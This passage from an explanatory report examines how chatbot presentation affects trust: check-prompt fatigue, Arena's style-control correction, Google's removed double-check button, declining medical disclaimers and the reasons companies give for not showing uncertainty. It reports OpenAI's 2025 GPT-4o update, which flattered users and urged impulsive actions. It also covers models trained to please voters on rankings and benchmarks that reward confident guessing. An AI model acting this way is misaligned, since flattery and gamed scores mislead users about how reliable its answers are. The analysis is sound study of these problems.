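People who see the same request to check every day may stop responding to it. Researchers who study hospital monitors call this alarm fatigue, when people who hear too many false alarms learn to ignore them. Bo and colleagues warn that their disclaimer could lose its effect in the same way. They suggest it might work best for new users, or for tools that people use only occasionally.

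These experiments provide no direct evidence of how quickly this would happen. Bo's participants saw four pieces of advice and typically finished the study in about 10 minutes. In the plan-checking experiment, people went through their checking step five times in about an hour. Those with assumption questions often examined more steps than required, which suggests they weren't just clicking through. But they were being paid and had been promised a bonus for good feedback. Someone who has had the same pop-up in their office software for six months has much less reason to answer carefully.

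Ignoring a prompt that appears with every answer can be sensible. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time, a user who checks every answer will find nothing wrong 19 times out of 20. For low-stakes questions, those checks may be more trouble than the errors they prevent. But dismissing the prompt becomes a problem if it turns into a habit and the user also does it when the answer is about a drug dose.

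Users should have more reason to heed the prompt if it appears only on risky answers, but then the software has to find them. The table gives a made-up example with 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong. It assumes that people respond to more of the prompts when a larger share of them appear on wrong answers.

| | Prompt on every answer | Good risk signal | Weak risk signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts shown | 1,000 | 130 | 210 |
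| Prompts on wrong answers | 50 | 35 | 20 |
| Share of prompts on wrong answers | 5% | 27% | 10% |
| Prompts that lead to a check | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Checks made | 200 | 52 | 63 |
| Wrong answers checked | 10 | 14 | 6 |

With the good signal, people check more of the wrong answers and make about a quarter as many checks. With the weak signal, they check fewer wrong answers than if the prompt had appeared every time, even though they respond to a larger share of prompts. In general, selective prompts reach more errors only if

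share of wrong answers prompted × selective response rate > response rate when every answer has a prompt

If a signal picks out 70% of the wrong answers, selective prompts reach more errors than constant ones only if people respond to them at more than 1.43 times the rate. If it picks out 40%, the rate must be more than 2.5 times as high. Selective prompts that reach fewer errors may still be the better choice if they save enough time. But users could take a missing prompt to mean that an answer is safe, as some people did with headlines that had no fact-checking warning.

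Martin-Boyle and colleagues' tool flags evidence as possibly unsupported when it matches the papers too poorly. In setting the cut-off, they had to weigh false alarms against missed errors. They chose a lenient one, partly to avoid alert fatigue, so some weakly supported evidence would have appeared without a flag.

A prompt can also depend on the stakes of the question instead of the model's confidence. Software can probably detect a question about a drug dose more easily than a false date in its own answer. Most of these prompts would still appear on correct answers, but checking would more often be worth the effort because the errors it might catch are serious. The prompt could name something specific to verify, such as the dose on the medicine's official label, and link to the label so that the check takes seconds.

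## Removing the effect of style from chatbot rankings

Presentation can also affect which chatbots people think are best. Chatbot Arena, a public ranking site that opened in 2023 and was later renamed LMArena and then Arena, scores models by visitors' votes between pairs of answers. If visitors tend to choose the answer that looks better, a company can raise its model's rank by training it to write longer, tidier answers that are no more accurate. To correct for this, the site uses style control, which estimates how much length and formatting affect the votes and removes that effect from the scores.

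### How votes become scores

On Arena, a visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better answer. According to its *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names after the vote, and votes cast after the names are revealed don't count. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear in the ranking.

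The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes. This statistical model gives each chatbot a strength and assumes that

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to B's. A value of 0 means each wins half the votes, and a value of 1 means A wins about 73%. The software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes together, so a model that wins half its votes against strong opponents scores higher than one that wins half against weak ones. The published scores use a scale like that of chess ratings, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1.

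Strength here means only that people prefer a model's answers. Voters often don't know which answer is right and don't have to check, so they may judge by visible features such as length and formatting. Steyvers and colleagues found that length can increase people's confidence in an answer. Headings and lists make an answer easier to scan.

Suspicion that style was affecting the rankings grew in 2024, when OpenAI's small, cheap GPT-4o mini ranked close to the best models. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* reviews the model's contests with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o mini had a distinctive style full of lists and line breaks, but Claude also refused too many requests, so it lost some votes for reasons unrelated to layout.

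### The correction step by step

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control that August. LMSYS is the research group that ran the site at the time. Its method counts four features of each answer: tokens, headings, bold passages and lists. For each feature, it works out the relative difference between the two answers:

*d* = (amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

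It then adds these differences to the Bradley-Terry formula:

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + *w*₁ × *d*(length) + *w*₂ × *d*(headings) + *w*₃ × *d*(bold) + *w*₄ × *d*(lists)

The software estimates each weight *w* from the votes, together with the strengths. It can separate the weights from the strengths because the same models meet many times, and the gap in length between their answers varies from question to question. If A does better against B when its answer is much longer than when both answers are about the same length, length gets a positive weight.

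Suppose that A and B are equally strong and neither uses formatting. A writes 600 tokens, B writes 300, and the weight on length is 0.75, a value made up for illustration.

*d*(length) = (600 − 300) / (600 + 300) = 1/3

added log-odds = 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.25

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^−0.25) ≈ 0.56

A wins about 56% of the votes, a log-odds of 0.25, only because its answers are longer. If they were always twice as long as B's, an ordinary ranking would put A about 43 points ahead. Style control attributes the 0.25 to length instead, so the two models tie. If A had won 62% of the votes, its log-odds would have been 0.49. Subtracting the 0.25 for length would leave 0.24, equivalent to winning about 56% of the votes.

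A 43-point lead can matter a lot near the top of the ranking. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which presents the site's open-source ranking code, includes a sample ranking without style control. Only 63 points separate first place from tenth in that sample.

LMSYS divides the difference between two answers by their total because 20 extra tokens hardly change a 500-token answer but double a 20-token one. But this gives a 40-token answer against a 20-token one the same adjustment as 600 tokens against 300, though few readers would find the shorter pair so different. It also gives one heading against none the same difference as twenty against none, which is 1, the highest possible.

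### Which models rose and fell

The table shows how some models' overall ranks changed when LMSYS removed the effects of length, formatting or both. Models can share a rank.

| Model | Ordinary rank | Length removed | Formatting removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
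| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Five of these models had tied for sixth place. With both corrections, they ranked from fourth (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to eighteenth (Grok-2 mini). On a separate ranking for hard questions, GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first.

In LMSYS's own figures, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B stayed sixth overall and moved only from fourth to third on hard questions, although LMSYS also describes it as rising substantially. When many models have similar scores, a small change in score can also produce a large change in rank.

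Length had by far the largest weight (0.249), followed by lists (0.031), headings (0.024) and bold text (0.019). These weights can't replace the 0.75 in the example, because LMSYS first rescaled the differences to make the weights comparable. When it left length out of the calculation, the weight on lists rose to 0.111, probably because answers with lists tend to be long and the weight then included some of the effect of length. The weights therefore show which features were associated with winning, and a developer who put the same text into a list wouldn't necessarily gain the votes that the weight on lists implies.

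### How the site uses style control in 2026

The main text ranking now appears to include the correction by default. Arena confirms that it uses style control, and a 26 August 2025 entry in its *Leaderboard Changelog* treats a ranking without style control as an exception. Arena had noticed that style affected votes differently in its ranking of search tools, so it returned that ranking to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model while it studied the difference.

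In *Text style control is out of sync*, a 2026 post on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, the user andreferretti complained that a model in the chatbot ranking site's top ten was missing from its published style-control data. Someone from the ranking site responded by updating the data, which also suggests that the ranking and the data should match.

In May 2026, Arena corrected for two other biases as it had for length, by adding a term to the formula for each. It had begun turning some ordinary one-model chats into contests, and found that voters in these favoured the answer on the left. Models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies also had an advantage.

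Other rankings also control for style, including the one described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*. Arena has started to rank models partly by what happens during longer tasks, such as how often their commands fail. How well an answer reads doesn't affect whether a command fails, but it could still affect some of Arena's other signals, such as whether users express disapproval.

### What the correction misses

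Longer answers are sometimes better. A worked solution to a maths problem is longer than a bare result, and the working may have helped the model get the problem right. LMSYS gives this kind of case as a limit of its method, which relies only on observed votes and so can't be used to determine why longer answers won. If half of A's advantage in the earlier example came from useful detail, A would deserve to win about 53% of the votes, but style control would still rank the two models as equal.

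Choosing the features also means deciding what counts as style. LMSYS mentions that the formula could include words associated with refusals. Removing the effect of refusals would raise the ranking of a model that declines too often, but someone who needed an answer would reasonably count a refusal against the model.

The four original features leave out tone. In April 2025, Arena had a language model sort chatbots' answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. When Arena corrected for tone and emojis as well as formatting, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, while the plainer Claude 3.7 rose.

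The 64% is a raw win rate, so it may partly reflect which models write cheerfully and what people ask them. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. Arena planned to add the correction for tone to all its categories, but its FAQ refers only to "style control" and doesn't list the features it corrects for.

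Developers have a reason to look for features that the formula doesn't adjust for. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena complained that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental Llama 4 model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena changed its policies as a result. A company that wants an early public score for an unreleased model must now confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. This stops companies from swapping models after the test, but they can still release a model trained to please voters.

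Even with a perfect correction for style, a ranking would still measure which answers people prefer, not which are true. If a voter believes an invented date because it sounds plausible, the vote counts as a preference for that answer's content. Style control doesn't use information about which answer was right, so it can't remove the effect of the voter's mistake.

Style control also corrects only the vote totals. In the example, length raises the expected result from 50 votes in 100 to 56, but the formula doesn't show which six votes changed. The voters still saw the long answer and may still believe it. Someone using a chatbot at home sees a single answer with its style intact, so style control can help them only indirectly, by giving companies less reason to pad their answers.

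### Showing every answer in the same format

To change what voters think, the site would have to change what they see, for example by rewriting both answers in one plain format before the vote. The rewritten answers would have no headings, bold text, emojis or cheerful opening, and would perhaps be similar in length. This is neutral presentation in the full sense because it acts before people judge the answers, while style control adjusts the votes afterwards.

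The literature search described earlier found no experiment that tested how much removing the formatting would help people spot errors. Yazan and colleagues' study of warm and neutral chatbots comes fairly close, but the neutral tone may only have made people more cautious, not better at spotting errors.

A common format would also have drawbacks. It would remove useful formatting, such as numbered steps in a recipe or a table for comparing prices. If a language model rewrote the answers, it might drop a caveat or correct a mistake, and voters would then be judging the rewriter's work. A false answer would lose its advantage over a true one that was badly laid out, but fluent prose would still make it read well, and voters would still need a way to tell which was true.

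Asking models to leave out formatting is easier than rewriting their answers, but it doesn't remove the models' style. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which model had written a text. With four small open models, it was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When the researchers told the models to use plain text without lists, bold or other markdown formatting, the classifier's accuracy fell only to 91.4%.

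Rewriting didn't hide the source very well either. The researchers tested this on five leading chatbots, so random guessing would identify the right one 20% of the time.

| What the classifier saw | Accuracy, five chatbots |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| Translation into Chinese | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% |
| Formatting marks only, with the words blanked out | 73.1% |

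Formatting alone revealed a good deal about which chatbot wrote an answer, but so did word choice and content. For example, ChatGPT tended to give detailed explanations, while Claude was more concise. Summarizing the answers hid their source best, presumably because it removed much of the detail, but some of that detail may have made one answer better than the other.

These results show that an evaluator can't assume two answers are stylistically equal once the headings and lists are removed. The remaining differences may not win votes, though, because a classifier trained on 10,000 answers from each model can detect habits that no voter would notice.

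In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked 12 models for essays, first without restrictions and then in "flowing prose" with no markdown. Almost all the headings, lists and bold text disappeared, but the em dashes that many people associate with AI writing disappeared in only some models.

| Long dashes per 1,000 words | No restrictions | Told to avoid markdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
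| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 |

In a further test, GPT-4.1 still used 3.86 dashes per 1,000 words after an explicit instruction not to use any. Freeburg suggests that the dashes are left over from the markdown in models' training data. That is speculative, because Meta's Llama models used none even though they probably learned from similar data. The study had at most ten essays per model in each condition. Eight published essays by people ranged from 0.33 to 17.12 dashes per 1,000 words. Software could replace the dashes, but a model's word choice and level of detail would be much harder to standardise.

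Rewriting is useful if it removes enough of what sways voters, even if traces of a model's style remain. An experiment could measure this directly. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers and experts compare deliberately flawed answers. Researchers could do the same with pairs in which one answer is right and the other contains a planted error. One group would see both answers in the models' own formats, a second would see both in plain text, a third would see formatting only on the wrong answer, and a fourth would see it only on the right one.

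If formatting misleads people, they should choose the wrong answer most often when only that answer has headings and lists. If giving both answers the same format helps, people should choose the right answer more often when both are plain than when both keep their original style. In 2024, LMSYS was planning randomised trials of length and markdown. Planting errors in the answers used in those trials would show whether plain answers make voters more accurate as well as changing which model they prefer.

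## What chatbot companies have adopted, and why they hold back

Google built colour-coded fact-checking into its chatbot in 2023, but by October 2026 the feature had disappeared from the chatbot's help page. OpenAI spent much of the same period adjusting ChatGPT's tone, largely in response to what users liked. Researchers at Microsoft, IBM and Meta have tested ways of showing that an answer may be wrong, but Google and OpenAI have publicly described few such displays in their own chatbots apart from source links.

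### Google's double-check button

Google's chatbot Gemini launched in 2023 as Bard. Microsoft's *Google Bard*, a page of design guidance, reproduces an early notice in which Google warned that Bard might display inaccurate information and told users to double-check its responses. At first, Google gave users little help with checking, since the "Google It" button sent their question to the search engine but left them to compare the results with Bard's answer.

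In September 2023, Google added a check of the answer itself, as Axios' *Google's Bard launches fact-check features as AI race continues* (2023) reported at the time. Platformer's *How Google taught AI to doubt itself* describes how it worked. The user pressed a button under the answer, and the software looked for web content about each statement it could evaluate. It then coloured the statements and let the user open what it had found. Google later gave the colours these meanings:

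| Colour | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Green | The search found content that was probably similar to the statement |
| Orange (brown at launch) | The search found content that was probably different, or found nothing relevant |
| None | There was too little information to evaluate the statement, or it wasn't meant as fact |

Platformer's reviewer tried the button on an answer about the band Radiohead. One sentence said the band had won six Grammys and nine Brit Awards. The button turned that sentence brown, and the search results contradicted the claim, since Radiohead had never won a Brit.

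This check used evidence from the web, so it could catch errors that comparing repeated answers would miss. But orange marked both contradicted claims and claims the search couldn't find, so an invented award and a real but obscure one could look the same. A mistake copied across many websites could well have turned green, because green didn't mean that anyone had confirmed the claim.

A bigger limitation was that people had to press the button, and someone convinced by a polished answer has little reason to. In the car-search experiment, few people who weren't shown colours followed up on a wrong answer. Jack Krawczyk, a senior product director at Google, told Platformer that checking every answer was often unnecessary because people wouldn't usually want to check a poem or a draft email. That is a fair reason not to check everything, but it doesn't explain why Google didn't check factual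 answers automatically. The software already left statements unmarked if they weren't meant as fact, so it could presumably have recognised a poem.

The button became harder to find. In 2024 it was directly under each answer. By March 2026, users had to open a "More" menu to reach it, according to Google's *View related sources & double-check responses from Gemini Apps*. By October 2026, Google had shortened the page's title to *View related sources from Gemini Apps* and deleted the instructions for double-checking. These edits are strong but indirect evidence that Google has removed the feature.

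Google doesn't appear to have announced the removal or published usage figures. Low use would be a plausible reason to drop the button, but it wouldn't mean people didn't want the check, since few are likely to press a button inside a menu.

Gemini still offers source links, within an answer or through a button below it. Some answers have none, and the links may lead to related content instead of evidence for a particular claim. The October page omits the March page's warning that Gemini could get things wrong even when it showed sources. Sources helped people in the study by Kim and colleagues, but links alone, unlike the colours, don't show which sentence needs checking.

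9to5Google (2026) reported in January that Google also offers an "Answer now" button, which lets people skip the model's in-depth thinking and get an answer sooner from the same model. Thinking is part of how the model produces an answer and isn't a check that users can rely on, but the button suggests that Google expects some users to value speed over care.

### The update that flattered users

OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of how it chose a chatbot's manner and got it wrong. In late April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also reinforced their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release.

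Training was partly the cause. Several reward signals score the model's responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. It also believes that users' ratings probably favoured agreeable responses.

OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users before releasing it. Such tests measure thumbs ratings, preferences between two responses and patterns of use, and the results were good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because users seemed to like it. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

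In this documented case, user approval outweighed a concern about how a chatbot behaved. The update changed both what the model agreed with and how warmly it wrote, so the case doesn't show the effect of presentation quality alone.

OpenAI has since promised to treat problems with hallucination (making things up), reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when user tests look good. If it keeps that promise, higher ratings alone shouldn't justify a more persuasive style.

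### What users missed about GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after they complained, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) recounts. They had several different complaints, so the episode doesn't prove that people won't accept a less warm chatbot.

Some complaints about GPT-5 replacing GPT-4o were about tone. According to OpenAI (2026), users preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. They also said they needed more time to move work such as generating creative ideas to another model. People might have made that second complaint even if GPT-5 had sounded the same, because it was about losing a tool.

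Others had become attached to GPT-4o, including a user quoted in Fortune (2026) who felt loved by it but not by other models. OpenAI had added safeguards to newer models that discouraged such relationships, so a warmer tone alone might not have satisfied this person. None of these accounts includes the number of complaints of each kind, so the episode can't show how many people would reject neutral wording in answers to factual questions.

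OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. Fortune put that at about 100,000 people. The percentage probably understates demand, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers. If subscribers made up 5% of daily users, for example, 0.1% of all users would equal 2% of subscribers.

### Warmth, brevity and fewer caveats

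OpenAI made its next main model warmer and gave users more control over its style. The announcement, *GPT‑5.1* (2025), includes a sample explanation of two baseball statistics that opens with "Nice, nerd stat time" and a cap emoji. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) noted that users had "openly rebelled" when ChatGPT's personality changed.

Users could now choose among eight styles, including "Friendly", "Professional" and "Efficient", which OpenAI describes as concise and plain. Some could also try separate settings for warmth, length, emojis and how easy an answer was to scan. OpenAI executive Fidji Simo explains the options in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, arguing that one default personality can't meet everyone's needs, just as there isn't only one way for a human assistant to act. The model's abilities stay the same whichever style people choose, according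 to the passage VentureBeat quoted.

ChatGPT users can therefore choose plainer output as a style preference, but none of the settings in the announcement controls how the chatbot expresses doubt. Users also can't easily tell whether a friendly tone is making them accept more wrong answers.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record several more changes of style in 2026:

| Date | Change to ChatGPT's default writing |
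|---|---|
| 22 January | More conversational, with a tone better suited to the context |
| 10 February | More measured, with the most important information more reliably first |
| 3 March | Fewer unnecessary caveats and dead ends, and less overly declarative phrasing |
| 16 March | Fewer teasers, such as "You'll never believe…" |
| 28 May | Easier to read, with fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses |

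The March change is the clearest sign of commercial pressure against expressing doubt, because OpenAI says the change directly reflected user feedback. But the same update also reduced overly declarative phrasing, so OpenAI wasn't simply making the chatbot sound more certain. Removing a caveat that appears on nearly every answer may do little harm, since such a caveat can't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. OpenAI doesn't explain in the notes how it decided which caveats were unnecessary.

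The May update made answers plainer but still polished. Having fewer bullet points may make an answer look less impressive, but if the answer is also easier to read, its claims could seem more likely to be true.

The release notes from late April 2025 to May 2026 list no confidence score or uncertainty highlighting for ChatGPT, though they cover models more than the interface. They do include a feature, available since March 2026, that lets GPT-5.4 Thinking show its plan before it finishes an answer, so that users can redirect it. Users could also look for flaws in the plan, but the notes don't mention prompting them with questions like those Ghosh and colleagues tested.

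### Answers that work like small apps

By October 2026, ChatGPT was also producing answers that combined text with graphics and interactive controls. TechRadar's *ChatGPT just changed how it works with 'Intelligent UI'* describes a retirement calculator, a bicycle diagram with working gears and a laptop comparison that changed as the user adjusted the importance of price, weight and battery life. The feature uses GPT-6 and is available to all users, paying or not.

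These controls can help users understand an answer. Someone who changes the assumed growth rate in a retirement calculator can see how much the result depends on that assumption, which a paragraph might not make clear. They are less likely to notice what the calculator leaves out.

Suppose a user saves £500 a month for 12 years and the calculator assumes 5% annual growth, compounded monthly. It shows about £98,400. If it ignores a 1% annual fee, growth is closer to 4% and the total is about £92,200. The user could lower the growth rate to correct the £6,200 error, but only if they already knew about the fee.

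TechRadar's reviewer similarly warns that an impressive graphic doesn't make the information behind it correct. The laptop comparison included an estimated battery life that he would have checked before buying. A working calculator may seem more reliable than a paragraph containing the same mistake, although the reviewer didn't test this.

### Where the medical disclaimers went

Chatbots have also become less likely to say that they aren't doctors. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) put 500 medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. The average share of answers with an explicit disclaimer, such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice", fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

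The first of those figures comes from a single model, and the mix of companies changed from year to year. Comparing older and newer models from the same company avoids that problem, and the rates still fall:

| Company | Older model | Answers with disclaimer | 2025 model | Answers with disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo (2022) | 26.3% | GPT-4.5 | 0% |
| xAI | Grok Beta (2023) | 6% | Grok 3 | 0% |
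| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024) | 57.2% | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus (2024) | 7.3% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.8% |

Even the 2022 model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, rarely gave a disclaimer on some dangerous subjects. It included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions.

Sharma and colleagues also tested models on 1,500 medical images and report that the average disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models. The second figure conflicts with their other results. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. The rates they report for the four 2025 models average about 10%. Disclaimers on images therefore seem to have become less common, but not nearly as rare as the paper's abstract suggests.

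The definition of a disclaimer matters even more. The researchers didn't count advice to see a doctor, because it doesn't describe the model's limits, but Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) did count it in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*. In July 2025 they gave four models 227 patients' descriptions of undiagnosed symptoms, and 97% of the 908 answers indicated that the person should consult a medical professional. More urgent cases got stronger advice. A language model rated the answers, and its agreement with doctors ranged from moderate to substantial.

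Chatbots may therefore have largely stopped saying "I'm not a doctor" while continuing to say "see a doctor". Neither sentence shows which claim in an answer is wrong, but "I'm not a doctor" at least warns about the source of the advice. "See a doctor" can sound like part of the advice, so someone told to see a doctor about a rash may still believe everything else in the answer.

Other studies found far more disclaimers than Sharma and colleagues did. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, tested ten chatbots on back pain in November 2025 and found disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to written questions. They counted phrases such as "for reference only; please consult a professional doctor" as disclaimers. The rate was 28% for questions with images, but only five questions had images.

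A looser definition of a disclaimer can't explain every difference between studies. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy* also required an explicit statement about the model's limits, yet it reported disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about hip X-rays. Sharma and colleagues found rates of 11.7% or less for GPT-4o on mammograms. The wording of the question, the type of image and the model version may all affect how often a disclaimer appears.

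Sharma and colleagues also accessed the models through programming interfaces, which wouldn't show any fixed notice a company's app displays around an answer. They found evidence that one kind of warning became less common under their test conditions, but this doesn't show that chatbots have stopped being cautious about health.

The study also doesn't explain why disclaimers became rarer. Models that interpreted images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64), but newer models also tended to be more accurate, so the effect of accuracy is hard to separate from other changes companies made over time. In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who wasn't involved in the study, told O'Donnell that removing disclaimers makes people worry less about false advice and use the tools more. This is a plausible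 motive for the companies, but it is an outsider's inference.

### Ratings that punish a useful warning

Companies have said more about why they change a chatbot's tone than about why they leave out uncertainty displays. The table separates what they have said from what is inferred.

| Possible reason | What a company has said or done | Does this explain the lack of uncertainty displays? |
|---|---|---|
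| Users would like the chatbot less | OpenAI cut caveats in response to feedback | Inferred |
| Benchmarks reward guessing | OpenAI researchers argued this in 2025 | Inferred |
| Users dislike waiting | OpenAI shortened thinking time because users preferred faster responses | Inferred |
| Many answers don't need checking | A Google executive told Platformer this in 2023 | Documented, but only for not running double-check automatically |
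| The warnings could backfire | Microsoft cautions designers about this | Inferred |
| Checking costs too much | No statement found | Inferred |
| Warnings could create legal risk | No statement found | Inferred |

The concern about satisfaction has some experimental support. People were less keen to use a medical search tool when its answers included "I'm not sure", and coloured figures may have slightly lowered ratings of the car-search tool. But a company that judges a warning by user feedback could reject it because it made answers seem less reliable, even when that was the warning's purpose.

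Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and users press thumbs-down whenever they notice an error. They notice 20 errors without highlighting and 50 when the chatbot highlights doubtful claims. Negative ratings rise from 2% to 5%, although the answers are the same. A test based on those ratings would favour the version without highlighting because its users miss more errors.

The company may have reason to fear those complaints. In the large experiment by Warren and colleagues, people who learned that a chatbot had been wrong were much less willing to use it again. By revealing errors, highlighting could drive users away even if it helped them avoid acting on them. To find out whether that benefit outweighed the loss of users, a company would have to check a sample of answers and follow users long enough to see whether they stayed.

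No chatbot company appears to have published a test of an uncertainty display on its own users. The experiments by researchers at Microsoft, IBM and Meta didn't test displays on people using those companies' own chatbots. OpenAI's account of its GPT-4o tests shows that it can compare versions of a chatbot on real users. Companies may have tested uncertainty displays this way without publishing the results.

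### Guessing, cost and legal risk

OpenAI's 2025 paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* explains how benchmarks can encourage confident guessing. Many benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and none by answering "I don't know". Companies that want high scores have a reason to train models to guess.

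The paper proposes taking away points for wrong answers. If the grader wants answers only when the model's chance of being right, *c*, is above a threshold *t*, a wrong answer should cost *t* / (1 − *t*) points. The average score for answering is then

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *c* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 60% sure would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so it does better to say that it doesn't know.

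This is a good explanation of why models guess, but a weak one of why interfaces don't show doubt. A chatbot can give its best guess and colour it red to mark it as uncertain, and this wouldn't lower its score on a benchmark that checks only the answer.

Computing cost explains why companies hold back on some designs better than it does for others. Generating 20 extra answers for comparison, as in *SpanUQ*, would be expensive for every casual question, and searching for each claim would add cost and delay. Using generation probabilities would add almost no cost because the model already calculates them, so cost can't explain why a company doesn't use them. A better explanation is that they are only weakly related to whether an answer is true.

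People do seem to mind waiting. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the standard thinking time for GPT-5.2 after seeing that users preferred faster responses, and it made another small cut in February. But a chatbot with a slow check could show the answer first and add colours a few seconds later, though some people would have stopped reading by then.

The strongest objection to most uncertainty displays is that the signals behind them are unreliable. Marking a wrong claim green could mislead the reader and damage the company's reputation. This is a good argument against colouring every word, but a company could start with tasks where its signal works well, such as checking whether a quotation appears in a document.

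Legal risk could encourage companies to post general notices but discourage them from showing confidence scores. A notice might help a company argue that it had warned the user. A high confidence score on a dangerous answer might look like an assurance, while a low one might show that the company had reason to doubt advice it still displayed. Reis and colleagues say it is unclear whether developers, institutions or users are responsible when patients are harmed. The rarity of disclaimers inside answers, though, suggests that companies don't see them as important legal protection. Companies may be relying on notices elsewhere or on their terms of service.

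Pataranutaporn argues that if companies leave people to judge the answers, they free themselves of the obligation to give correct advice. The same criticism could apply to a confidence score if a company used it to shift blame to users instead of fixing preventable errors.

### Customers who might pay for doubt

There is some commercial case for these designs. IBM employees ranked an answer with colour-coded phrases above a plain one, so at least some users like to see uncertainty when it is easy to read. A company could offer the colours as a setting, much as ChatGPT offers a choice of tone. The people who most need the colours might never turn them on, but the company could at least learn who keeps using them.

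Businesses have a stronger reason to want warnings, because their errors can be expensive. Suppose highlights make an employee spend an extra two minutes on each answer and help them catch one more error in every 200 answers. Catching that error takes 400 extra minutes, or $400 of work at $60 an hour. The highlights are worth using if the average error would cost the business more than $400. For a law firm, an invented case in a court filing could easily cost more than that. Platformer mentions a lawyer who submitted ChatGPT's citations without realising that every case was made up.

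OpenAI already expects some customers to wait longer for more reliable answers. When it released o3-pro to Pro and Team subscribers in June 2025, it recommended the model for hard questions where reliability was worth a wait of a few minutes. In one of OpenAI's tests, o3-pro passed a question only if it answered correctly on all four attempts. But customers who ask a question once get a single answer and can't see whether three more attempts would have produced the same one.

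This shows demand for a more reliable model, but not necessarily for a display of its uncertainty. A business might rather pay for fewer errors than for help finding them. But as long as some errors remain, its employees have to decide which answers to check, and a good warning could save them from checking everything. That businesses would pay extra for such a warning is still an inference, because the evidence here includes no sales or customer trials of one.
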